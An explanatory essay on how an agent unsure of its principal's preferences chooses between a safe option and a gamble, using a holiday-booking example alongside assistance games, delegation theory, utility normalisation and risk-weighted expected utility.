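# When an agent unsure of its principal's preferences takes a gamble, and how the principal can steer it

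## The problem: a principal, an agent and three options

People often hand a decision to someone else. A patient lets a doctor pick the treatment, an investor lets an adviser choose funds, and many people now let an AI system book, buy or write for them. In economics, the principal is the person for whom a decision is made, and the agent is whoever makes it. Even a capable agent with no aims of its own may not know what the principal wants. It can then choose something she will accept whatever her preferences are, bet on its best guess about them, or ask her. Research on this choice is spread across decision theory, game theory, the ethics of risk and the study of AI systems that learn human preferences, and the subject has no single founding text.

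*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives about the simplest case. An assistant goes to the shop for apples because it thinks the person it works for likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned with her because it is trying to do what she wants, and he attributes the mistake to its knowledge, not its motives. The assistant also has to decide whether to ask her first, weighing how much the matter means to her, how sure it is of its guess and how much the question would annoy her. Its ignorance of what she wants is preference uncertainty.

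### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how good a consequence is by someone's own standards. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual construction, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and a utility function assigns a number to every consequence. Together, these give an option, which is a payoff for each state. Two people with different utility functions therefore get different options from the same act.

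An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When a decision-maker does not know which payoff will come about, the standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book her a week's holiday. Option B is a week by the sea and option C is a week in the mountains. Each is worth 10 to a principal who prefers it and 0 to one who prefers the other. Option A, a lakeside town with hills behind it, is worth 6 to both. The agent assigns probability p to her preferring B and 1 − p to her preferring C. The numbers are invented for illustration.

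| Option | Worth, if she prefers B | Worth, if she prefers C | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |

A is the safe option because it is acceptable, though not best, under every preference the principal may have. B and C are gambles because each is best under one hypothesis about her preferences and bad under the other. When p is 0.5, B and C each have an expected utility of 5, which is lower than A's. When p is 0.9, B's expected utility is 9, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses B over A.

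### A gamble with a certain result

Booking B is a gamble even when the agent is quite certain what it will bring about (a room, a beach, seven nights), because the agent does not know how much all this is worth to its principal. Suppose a second agent knows that its principal loves the sea but gives a probability of 1 − p to the hotel's closing before she arrives, which would leave her with a holiday worth 0. B has an expected utility of 10p for that agent too. The arithmetic is the same whether an agent is unsure about preferences or about outcomes, and an agent that books B takes the same kind of chance either way.

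To learn about the hotel, the agent has to look at the world, but to learn about sea and mountains it has to learn about the principal, who already knows the answer and can act to reveal it. The two cases also differ in where their utilities come from. In the hotel case, the 10 and the 0 come from one person's utility function, whereas the 10 of a sea-lover and the 10 of a mountain-lover come from two different possible utility functions, and the calculation assumes that both use the same scale.

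In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make this distinction in their notation for a game between a human and a robot, which later researchers call an assistance game. The symbol s stands for the state of the world, which changes as the players act, and θ stands for the human's preferences, which stay fixed. Only the human sees θ at the start, though both players know beforehand how likely each value is. Both receive the same reward, which is the human's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do just as well if the robot keeps only the current state and its current belief about θ, and discards the history of the game. In the holiday case that belief is the single number p.

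Their worked example has nearly the same structure as the holiday case. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The mixed batch is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ), which is 50 whatever θ is, so it is a safe option. The 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is 90 to someone who cares only about paperclips and nothing to someone who cares only about staples. The holiday case has only these two extremes, but here θ can also take any value in between, so the robot may face a human who is nearly indifferent and for whom a wrong guess makes little difference.

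In the office the human moves first, and she can make only two items. These add little compared with the robot's output, so her move mainly serves to show the robot what she likes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) turns the assistance game into a signalling game, in which a sender with private information sends a message and a receiver acts on it. The message is a record of the human's choices, from which the machine works out the probability of each of her possible utility functions. This is one possible source of p. The receiver here aims to maximise the sender's utility, which signalling games do not generally require.

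### An agent that shares her aims

The economic theory of delegation starts from the opposite assumption. It goes back to Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out its standard form. A state θ between 0 and 1 determines which action is right. The agent sees θ and the principal does not. The principal loses (a − θ)² from an action a, so she would like a to equal θ. The agent loses (a − θ − b)², so it would like a to equal θ + b, where the constant b measures its bias. The paper's example is a local manager who knows a new market better than headquarters does but likes big investments too much. Headquarters cannot pay him to behave otherwise and can only limit the actions open to him, then let him choose among the rest.

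If the principal knows how likely the various states are, and the probabilities meet a regularity condition, she does best to permit a single interval of actions. Two 2026 papers examine what she should do if she knows nothing about the probabilities. In one, by He and colleagues, she minimises the largest loss that any state could cause. With a fixed list of permitted actions, she has two crude choices: permit everything from 0 to 1 and risk a loss of b², or dictate the action 1/2 and risk a loss of 1/4. She can do better by choosing the list at random. Suppose b = 1/2, and that with probability 1/3 she permits only the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3 she permits everything from 1/2 to 1. Her worst expected loss then falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

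The best rule that He and colleagues find always permits one default action and always bars a band of actions just above it. It may also permit an interval of actions beyond the band, whose ends the principal draws at random. For b = 1/2, by their formulas, the default is about 0.41, the top of the barred band is 0.59 or higher, and the worst expected loss falls to about 0.17. The band is needed because an agent in the lowest state, which would like the action 1/2, would otherwise choose an action slightly above the default.

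McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, let the bias vary from state to state. Their principal sometimes does best by answering each of the agent's reports with a different lottery over actions. The extra spread hurts both parties, but it lets her separate agents who have seen different states. If the agent's lowest ideal action is at least as high as her highest, she should ignore its reports and take the action midway between her own lowest and highest ideal actions.

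That midway action resembles option A. But the principal in delegation theory settles for a compromise because she can't rely on the agent's motives, whereas the assistant books the lakeside town because it can't tell what its principal likes. If the bias b is zero, delegation theory has no problem left to solve, because the agent sees θ and wants what the principal wants, so she lets it choose freely. The holiday problem has no bias either, but its hidden quantity is the principal's own preference, which she sees and the agent does not. Restricting the agent's options also does little for her, because if she knows enough to rule out C, she could just as well say that she prefers B.

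An agent without bias, one that wants exactly what its principal wants, is an idealisation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that employees have desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because people who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. But a system whose behaviour comes from training may not end up wanting what it was trained to pursue. Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective for which its developers optimised it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, and it would be wrong to conclude that this is what motivates them. The idealisation is still useful because anything such an agent does wrong must come from its beliefs or its way of deciding, not from a conflict of interest.

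### When the principal is the one in doubt

Herrmann and colleagues study how a principal decides whether to trust an AI agent with a task. The principal is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and what actions it can take. In a small example, she thinks two states, a and b, are equally likely. One bet pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and another pays the reverse. If she chooses a bet herself, her expected payoff is 0. The agent would assign a probability of 0.8 to state a if a were the case, and 0.9 to state b if b were, so it would pick the winning bet in either state. Her expected payoff from delegating is therefore 1.

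Handing every decision to the agent would require much more. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must be ready to follow its estimates on any subject: if she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself. Herrmann and colleagues show that she also needs near-perfect alignment if the agent's values may differ from hers. For particular kinds of task, she can tolerate considerable misalignment if the agent knows enough more than she does or can do enough that she cannot.

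They place this question before the assistance game, so she first decides whether to delegate, and then the agent tries to find out what she wants. In practice the two steps are hard to separate, because she cannot value delegating the holiday without some forecast of what the assistant will book when it is unsure what she wants.

### Two meanings of steering

Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, a 2018 abridgement of a document from 2014, uses "steering" in a very broad sense. Christiano asks whether programmers who could use human-level abilities, such as answering questions or learning from examples, as black boxes could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. He counts a program as useful enough for a task if any project that relies on the human could switch to the program without much extra cost, labour or harm.

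Christiano's example is an AI system running an academic conference. Spelling out everything that makes a conference good seems hopeless. A system that imitates successful organisers can never do better than they did, and one that maximises an easily obtained measure of satisfaction will produce a conference that scores well on that measure, whether or not it is good. He adds that even unlimited computing power would not obviously help. An agent's ignorance of one principal's preferences is a small part of this problem.

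Game theorists use "steering" more narrowly. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) describe a mediator who watches players repeat a game, each pursuing their own payoffs. She uses advice and payments to move them to an equilibrium she has picked, meaning a pattern of play that no player can improve on by departing from it alone. This would be trivial with unlimited money, so they study how far she can get with payments that shrink, on average, towards zero. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) consider a mediator who knows her own aim but not the players' utilities. The holiday problem is the reverse, because the principal who does the steering knows the preferences that count and the agent does not.

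Steering here means roughly what it means in game theory, which is getting the agent to choose the intended option through information or incentives, without making the choice for it. A woman steers her assistant if she mentions that she hated her last week in the mountains and the remark raises p enough to make B the assistant's best option. Booking the seaside hotel herself would not count as steering. Incentives matter less here than among self-interested players, because the agent already counts the principal's gain as its own. She therefore steers mainly through information, which she will often have to supply before she knows which options will turn up.

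When does the agent choose the gamble over the safe option? How is this decision affected by choices that nobody ever reaches, such as the answer the principal would have given to a question the agent never asks? What must she tell the agent to get the choice she intends?

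## When the gamble has the higher expected value

An agent that maximises expected utility books the week by the sea (B) over the lakeside town (A) when 10p is greater than 6, where p is the probability that the principal prefers the sea. This requires p to be above 0.6. At p = 0.7, B has an expected utility of 7, so the agent gambles. At p = 0.5, it books A. It books the mountains (C) only when 10(1 − p) is greater than 6, so when p is below 0.4.

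The threshold depends on how much the principal stands to gain or lose. If she prefers the sea, B leaves her 4 better off than A would, and if she prefers the mountains, it leaves her 6 worse off. B therefore has the higher expected value when 4p > 6(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.6. If a week in the wrong place were worth −20 to her instead of 0, a wrong guess would leave her 26 worse off than A, and p would have to be above 26/30, or about 0.87. But if the lakeside town were worth only 4, B and C would both have a higher expected value than A at p = 0.5, and the agent would gamble even with no idea whether she prefers the sea or the mountains.

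### Uncertainty without caution

Being unsure of its principal's preferences does not by itself make an agent careful. If the agent can learn nothing more, it acts exactly as if it were certain of one utility function, the average of all those it considers possible, weighted by probability. Each option's average is its worth to a sea-lover times p plus its worth to a mountain-lover times 1 − p. At p = 0.7 this gives 6 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so the agent books B, as would an agent certain that its principal had these average tastes.

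The result still holds if the agent is unsure what its actions will bring about, provided that this doesn't depend on her preferences. Write P(θ) for the probability of preferences θ, P(s | a) for the probability that act a leads to consequence s, and u_θ(s) for how good s is by the standards of θ. The expected utility of a is then

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_s P(s | a) u_θ(s) = Σ_s P(s | a) ū(s), where ū(s) = Σ_θ P(θ) u_θ(s).

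Both sides add up the same products in a different order. On the right, the agent's uncertainty about θ enters only through the single function ū, so the formula has the same form for an uncertain agent as for a certain one.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this as well known for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. They point out that it depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward. That condition fails when a human can switch the agent off, because if she does, the agent gets evidence that it has misjudged what she wants.

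*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes that anyone who wants a cautious agent should look at how much the agent expects to learn. Uncertainty would usually be measured by the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which in the holiday case is highest at p = 0.5. But an agent can have high entropy and still expect no future observation to change its mind, and it then acts on the average function. Expected learning also falls towards zero as the agent keeps acting. michaelcohen thinks this happens fast, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that the theorem cited for this describes only what happens in the limit.

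Shah has no objection to an agent that acts on the average, provided that the principal's true utility function is among those it considers and that it interprets the evidence correctly. He thinks both conditions are hard to meet. For example, if the principal hates travelling, no mixture of a sea-lover's and a mountain-lover's tastes will describe her, whatever the value of p.

### A choice that is certainly not the best

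At p = 0.5 the agent books a holiday it knows is not her favourite. Moral philosophers have argued over whether such a choice can be right, mostly using a case from Frank Jackson, which *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes in full. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson holds that she ought to prescribe A, although she knows one of the other two would be better.

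Jackson's description has no numbers, so suppose relief is worth 6, a cure 10 and death −10,000. Jill would then have to be more than 99.96% sure that B was the cure for its expected utility to exceed A's.

Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) gives a similar case and refers to an earlier one by Donald Regan. Floodwater is rising around ten miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Rescuers can close one of three gates before they find out which shaft the miners are in.

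| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Expected number saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close Gate 1 | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| Close Gate 2 | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| Close Gate 3 | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

Parfit says that the rescuers ought to close Gate 3, even though someone who knew where the men were would save one more man. He calls an act objectively right if it is what one ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe. Closing Gate 3 is subjectively right and certain to be objectively wrong. The rescuers should gamble on Gate 1 only if the probability that the men are in shaft A exceeds 0.9. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) quotes a later version by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, in which the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and one of the ten men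 dies if they block neither.

The argument depends on the agent's certainty that she will miss the best outcome. Suppose a doctor can only give a risky drug or withhold it, and doesn't know which would be better. A review of Michael Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains why this simpler case does not refute the view that one ought to do what is in fact best. A doctor who accepts that view will conclude that she doesn't know what she ought to do, so she can withhold the drug without believing that she is doing wrong. Jill is sure that A is not the best drug, so if she accepted the view, she would believe that giving A was wrong.

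Mason reports that Fred Feldman describes a case with the same structure but insists that the right act is the one that would actually be best. Mason agrees with Jackson about Jill but thinks that the example is not an argument by itself, since people use "right" in several senses. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug works, she can naturally say that B would have been the right drug, while the patient can just as naturally say that she did the right thing.

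Jill also can't use Feldman's view alone to decide what to prescribe while she is ignorant. She needs a second rule, and the obvious candidate is to choose whatever is most likely to be best.

### Doing what she most probably prefers

Applied to a principal's preferences, this rule rests on three premises.

1. An agent that acts for a principal should choose the option that she prefers to all the others.
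2. If it does not know which option that is, it should choose the one most likely to be it.
3. The lakeside town is never that option, because a sea-lover prefers B and a mountain-lover prefers C.

The agent should therefore book B whenever p is above 0.5 and C whenever p is below 0.5, and never A, however good A is. At p = 0.51, B has an expected utility of 5.1 and A has 6, but the agent would book B even if A were worth 9.9. Rescuers following the same rule would close Gate 1 if they thought the men were 51% likely to be in shaft A, and would save 5.1 men on average instead of 9.

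Parfit considers the rule in the form "do what is most likely to be objectively right" and rejects it as too simple. If an agent knows its principal's preferences, it can choose the option she ranks first. The rule extends this approach to an agent that is unsure of her preferences, without accounting for how much she loses if the agent guesses wrong.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* draws a similar contrast in machine learning. It compares two ways for a machine to choose a new option to recommend in place of the one its user already has. The machine can pick the option most likely to seem better to her, or the one with the largest expected improvement. If it knows her tastes exactly and she never errs, the first strategy may settle on any option that beats the old one, however slightly, whereas the second finds her favourite. The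 paper calls the first strategy "corporate" because it would lead to a long series of exchanges with the user, and companies that charge by use would profit from them.

The rule still has merit, because some preferences are all or nothing. If the principal wants to visit the village where her mother was born, and the agent has to guess between two villages, a town halfway between them is worth nothing to her. Here the rule chooses the same option as maximizing expected utility. Over many such choices, it also gives her what she most wants more often than any other rule that uses the same beliefs.

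A better defence of the rule is that the agent needs to know only which option ranks first under each hypothesis and how likely each hypothesis is. To calculate expected utility, it must also compare what a sea-lover gains from the sea with what a mountain-lover gains from the mountains, and it is far from clear how the agent could make that comparison.

But the rule depends heavily on how the agent divides up the hypotheses. Suppose some sea-lovers prefer the north coast and others prefer the south. The agent gives each kind a probability of 0.32 and gives mountain-lovers 0.36. The mountains are now the most probable favourite, so the rule selects them, although the probability that she prefers the coast to the mountains is 0.64. If sea-lovers value their favourite coast at 10 and the other at 9, the north coast has an expected utility of 6.08, against 6 for A and 3.6 for the mountains.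 Expected utility is much less sensitive to the division, because it takes into account that a lover of one coast would be nearly as happy on the other.

### When one hypothesis has larger numbers

In the miners case, it is obvious how to compare the table's two columns, because a life saved in one shaft counts the same as a life saved in the other. But the two columns of the holiday table come from different utility functions. Suppose somebody multiplies every payoff under the C hypothesis by ten.

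| Option | Worth, if she prefers B | Worth, if she prefers C | Expected utility at p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 60 | 22.2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 30 |

The agent still thinks it more likely that she prefers the sea, and a mountain-lover still ranks the options in the same order, but the agent now books the mountains. Multiplying the payoffs affects its choice in the same way as multiplying the odds. At p = 0.7, the odds that she prefers the mountains are 3 to 7. With payoffs ten times as large, the agent chooses as if the odds were 30 to 7, or p were about 0.19. It now books C when p is below about 0.87 and B only when p is above about 0.94. With a multiplier of 1,000, it would book the mountains even if it were 99% sure that she preferred the sea.

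Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studies agents that average in this way, first over outcomes and then over the utility functions a user might have. He warns that their decisions depend on exactly how one represents each utility function, and he uses the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which the averages make sense.

Choices between sure things reveal the order of a person's preferences, but not how strong those preferences are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a worked example in which a machine estimates a person's hidden utility function from her choices between pairs of options. After 30 choices, the estimate produces the same preferences as the hidden function but still has different values. More choices of this kind cannot determine the values, because any function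 that keeps the order fits the choices equally well.

Choices between lotteries reveal more. Suppose a sea-lover is indifferent between the lakeside town for certain and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the sea and a 0.4 chance of the mountains. Then the utility of the lakeside town is six tenths of the way from that of the mountains to that of the sea. Utilities of 0 for the mountains, 6 for the lakeside town and 10 for the sea fit this, but so do 0, 60 and 100. Her choices determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit.

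The choice of unit makes no difference within a single utility function, because it multiplies all the options alike, but it matters when the agent averages two functions. The principal has only one of the two sets of preferences. If she loves the sea, none of her choices compares her pleasure there with the pleasure she would have taken in the mountains had she been a mountain-lover. Under either hypothesis, she would make the same choices whether one function was multiplied by 1, 10 or 1,000 relative to the other.

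Economists meet this problem when they compare different people's preferences, but here it arises for one person. One way to solve it is to find something that the principal values equally under both hypotheses. Suppose she would pay £400 to exchange A for B if she preferred the sea, and £4,000 to exchange A for C if she preferred the mountains. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, the multiplier is 10, and the agent is right to book the mountains at p = 0.7. Her choices don't establish that assumption, but it is reasonable for a holiday because nearly all her other tastes are the same under both hypotheses. It is much weaker for a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient cares more about living longer or about living without pain, because that difference could change what almost everything else, including money, is worth to the patient.

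### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

An agent without such an anchor can adopt a convention such as range normalisation, which rescales every utility function to run from 0 for its worst option to the same fixed number, say 10, for its best. In the tenfold table, this turns 60, 0 and 100 back into 6, 0 and 10. The expected utilities at p = 0.7 are again 6 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so the agent books B. The rationale is that hypotheses about her should be weighted only by their probability.

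Suppose the principal would be only mildly disappointed by the mountains if they preferred the sea, but miserable by the sea if they preferred the mountains. The larger numbers in the second case would then reflect a real difference in how much the principal minds a wrong choice, and range normalisation would erase it.

Range normalisation also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the decision. Suppose we add option D to the original payoffs, a week in a windowless mountain hut, worth 0 to a mountain-lover and −30 to a sea-lover. A sea-lover's utilities now run from −30 to 10, and after rescaling the sea (B) is worth 10 to her, the lake (A) 9 and the mountain hotel (C) 7.5. The differences between these three options have shrunk to a quarter of their size for a sea-lover and stayed the same for a mountain-lover. At p = 0.7, B has an expected utility of 7, A has 8.1 and C has 8.25,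 so the agent books the mountain hotel only because the hut was on the list.

Variance normalisation uses the values of all the options instead of only the best and the worst. It rescales the utility functions so that the options' values have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean) under each one. With this method, the agent also goes back to booking B in the tenfold table, since multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by ten. But the method doesn't solve the problem of the hut. With D on the list, the standard deviation of the payoffs is about 15.7 for a sea-lover and 4.2 for a mountain-lover, and at p = 0.7 the agent again books C, though only by a small margin.

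It also makes the decision depend on how the agent counts options. Suppose that p is 0.61 and the agent uses the original table, where it narrowly prefers B to A. If nine equally good mountain hotels replace the one, the principal has no new kind of holiday to choose from, but the standard deviation falls from about 4.1 under both hypotheses to about 3.2 for a sea-lover and 3.0 for a mountain-lover. Rescaling then gives the sea-lover's preferences slightly less weight than the mountain-lover's, and the agent switches to A. Range normalisation avoids this problem, because adding copies of an option doesn't change the best and worst values.

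An agent with no information about the strength of its principal's preferences could reasonably use range normalisation over a list of options fixed in advance. Fixing the list at least prevents stray options added later from changing the agent's choice. Once the agent has some information, even a rough idea that a wrong guess would do more harm under one hypothesis, it should use that instead.

The most-probable-preference rule also amounts to a convention about scale, even though it selects B at p = 0.7 whatever the multiplier. An agent that follows it chooses exactly as if it had set the best option under each hypothesis to 1 and every other option to 0. This convention is extreme because it treats the lakeside town as no better than the wrong holiday.

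### When nothing ranks the options

An agent may also decline to choose a scale. Let k be the number by which it should multiply the payoffs under the C hypothesis, and let p be 0.7. B has the highest expected utility if k is below about 1.56, A if k is between about 1.56 and 3.5, and C if k is above 3.5. An agent that knows only that k is between 1 and 10 therefore has a reason to choose each option but no overall ranking of them.

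*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* sets out two ways to choose with several utility functions at once. The first discards an option only if some other option is better under all the functions, and in the original holiday table it discards nothing. The second keeps only options that are best under at least one function, so it keeps B and C and drops A, the safe option. But if the agent considers the average functions for every k from 1 to 10 instead of the two pure hypotheses, the second method also keeps A, because A is best under some of them.

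The principal herself may be unable to rank the options. The paper describes a person who judges options by two utility functions. One option scores 9.1 on the first and 8.88 on the second, while another scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither is better on both, and she declines to choose. She may know her own mind and still have no settled way to trade one standard against the other.

People who collect preference data for AI systems usually make her choose anyway. In the paper's model, the weight she gives each of the two standards varies from one occasion to the next, so she sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function treats this variation as error. The paper therefore recommends letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and shows that a machine can learn both utility functions from such answers.

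The holiday case shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the principal judges holidays by both a sea-lover's and a mountain-lover's standards, and means to give the sea-lover's a weight of 0.55. If the weight she actually applies varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick B over C about seven times in ten. An agent that takes this to mean there is a 0.7 probability that she is simply a sea-lover will book B, even though B is worth 5.5 by her intended weights and A is worth 6.

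Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. If she were exactly indifferent between B and C, a free dinner at the seaside hotel would be enough to decide between them. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, describes things that are only "imprecisely equally good", where neither is better and improving one may still not make it better than the other. If an agent offers the dinner and she is still as undecided as before, it has learned that she was not exactly indifferent.

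An agent can also be unable to rank its options because it doesn't know the probabilities. Mason discusses a case by Holly Smith about a doctor, Harry, who has three treatments that might each cure his patient. Harry knows that the worst each could do is cost the patient the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand, respectively, but he knows none of the probabilities, so he has no p to compare with a threshold. A colleague tells him, without giving any probabilities, that the treatment that endangers only the foot does not have the best prospects. Mason replies that if what is best for Harry to do depends on the beliefs he actually has, the remark does not change it, because the remark is about what is best on the colleague's evidence.

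In the model with several utility functions, an agent that cannot rank its options stays undecided and does nothing. A travel assistant can't do that for long, because hotels fill up and staying at home has its own value to the principal. The paper mentions evidence that people often choose in two stages, first narrowing the options to those that no other option beats, then picking among them by a secondary standard. If the agent's secondary standard is to avoid the worst result, it will book the lakeside town, unless the first stage has ruled it out.

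## Whose attitude to risk the agent should apply

An expected-utility calculation values a 0.7 chance of a good holiday at exactly seven tenths of the holiday's value. Many people would instead choose a certain week by the lake worth 6 over a 0.7 chance of a week by the sea worth 10, even if they have judged both holidays and the odds correctly. An agent acting for such a person has to decide whether to share her caution, and it needs a way to include that caution in its calculations.

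### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory explains Alice's choice well, because the second $50 has less utility for her. The theory has to give the same explanation for Bob's choice, although that explanation is false of him.

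Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who is cautious only because extra money matters less to her the more she has. If she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

Buchak therefore adds a risk function r to the usual utilities and probabilities. For a gamble with two possible results, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted expected utility is

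u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the worst result gets less weight than its probability. With more than two results, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst and adds the increase in utility at each step up, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that far. Take a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. It pays $2 on average, but someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally values it at 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38.

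Squaring the probabilities means valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries. For the week by the sea (B) at p = 0.7, both tries succeed with probability 0.49, so B is worth 4.9. The lakeside town (A) is still worth 6, so the agent books it. The agent now books B only when p² is above 0.6, which requires p above about 0.775, and books the mountains (C) only when p is below about 0.225. The range of p in which it books A has widened from 0.2 to about 0.55.

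| Risk function r(p) | Worth of B at p = 0.7 | B beats A when p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √p (seeks risk) | 8.4 | 0.36 |
| p (neutral) | 7 | 0.6 |
| p² (avoids risk) | 4.9 | 0.775 |
| 0 unless p = 1 (looks only at the worst result) | 0 | never, short of certainty |

The formula also fits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. Squaring the probabilities can account for both choices, because raising a probability from 99% to 100% then adds more than nine times as much weight as raising it from 10% to 11%.

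Many decision theorists still hold that a rational person maximises expected utility. Buchak thinks that rationality doesn't dictate a person's risk function, just as it doesn't dictate what they want. She describes the function as how a person goes about getting what they want when they can't be sure of getting it, rather than as a belief about how things will go or a desire for more or less risk. If Buchak is right, an agent that knows its principal's utilities and has settled on its probabilities still doesn't know which option to choose for the principal.

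### Her attitude or the agent's

Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three answers. The chooser may apply any rationally permissible attitude to risk, including his own; he must apply one particular attitude, whatever he or the other person thinks; or he must apply the other person's attitude. Thoma's example is a patient choosing between a treatment that is certain to shorten her life by two years and one that has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen, an average loss of 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally might reasonably choose either, so a relative or doctor choosing for her needs to know more than how she values the years.

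In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, the philosopher Makins (2023) argues that doctors should apply the patient's attitude to risk. Most people already accept that a doctor should defer to the patient's view of how good or bad each possible result would be. One reason to defer to her attitude to risk as well is that a doctor respects her autonomy by approximating the decision she would make, and she would use her own attitude to make it. The other reason concerns her welfare, since her preferences about risk seem to count as much as her other preferences, whether getting what she prefers makes her better off or is merely good evidence of what does.

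One objection to adopting the patient's risk attitude is that it may be only a style of deciding. Some patients write lists of pros and cons and others go with their gut, and nobody expects a doctor to copy them. Makins also considers a habitually cautious patient who wishes she were bolder, and a gambler who thinks himself foolhardy. It would be odd to make medical decisions for either of them in the manner they regret. He proposes that the doctor defer to the attitude the patient would endorse on reflection. This also answers the objection about style, because a patient can have desires about how others should decide for her even if her risk attitude is not itself a desire. But it makes the doctor's job harder, because he can't infer the endorsed attitude from her past choices.

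Thoma thinks the answer depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the doctor picks the riskier treatment for a cautious patient and she loses no years. If she was cautious only to get more years, she has everything she wanted. If she also minded the risk itself, the doctor has deprived her of something. The case for deferring to her attitude is strong if she minds the risk itself but much weaker if her caution is only a means, because the doctor is then still pursuing her ends in a reasonable way. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* adds that a cautious person may be happy for someone acting for her to be more daring.

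The philosopher Luc Bovens defends choosing more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, arguing that the chooser will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma replies that if the chooser really is entitled to decide which attitude to risk to apply, it is unclear why he may be more cautious than the other person would be but not less.

### When her attitude is unknown

An agent that knows little about its principal's tastes will often know even less about her attitude to risk. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) sets out and criticises Buchak's rule for this case. Buchak's argument runs roughly as follows.

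1. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, so nobody can tell from a person's utilities and the odds which gambles she would take.
2. Someone who chooses for her should not impose his own attitude. If he knows hers, he should use it.
3. If he doesn't know hers, he may take only those risks that no reasonable person in her position could reject.
4. For all he knows, she avoids risk as strongly as a reasonable person can, and such a person could reject anything riskier than she would choose herself. Nobody could reasonably reject a choice within these limits as too cautious.
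5. He should therefore choose as if she had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

Buchak supports this with the case of an acquaintance in pain from either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would leave mild pain if the muscle is pulled and moderate pain if it is in spasm. She thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

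She also suggests roughly where the limit lies: caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is reasonable, but close to the limit. That weighting means r(0.5) is 1/6, which holds if r(p) is p raised to the power of about 2.6. With that risk function, B is worth about 4.0 at p = 0.7, and the agent books the sea only if p is above about 0.82.

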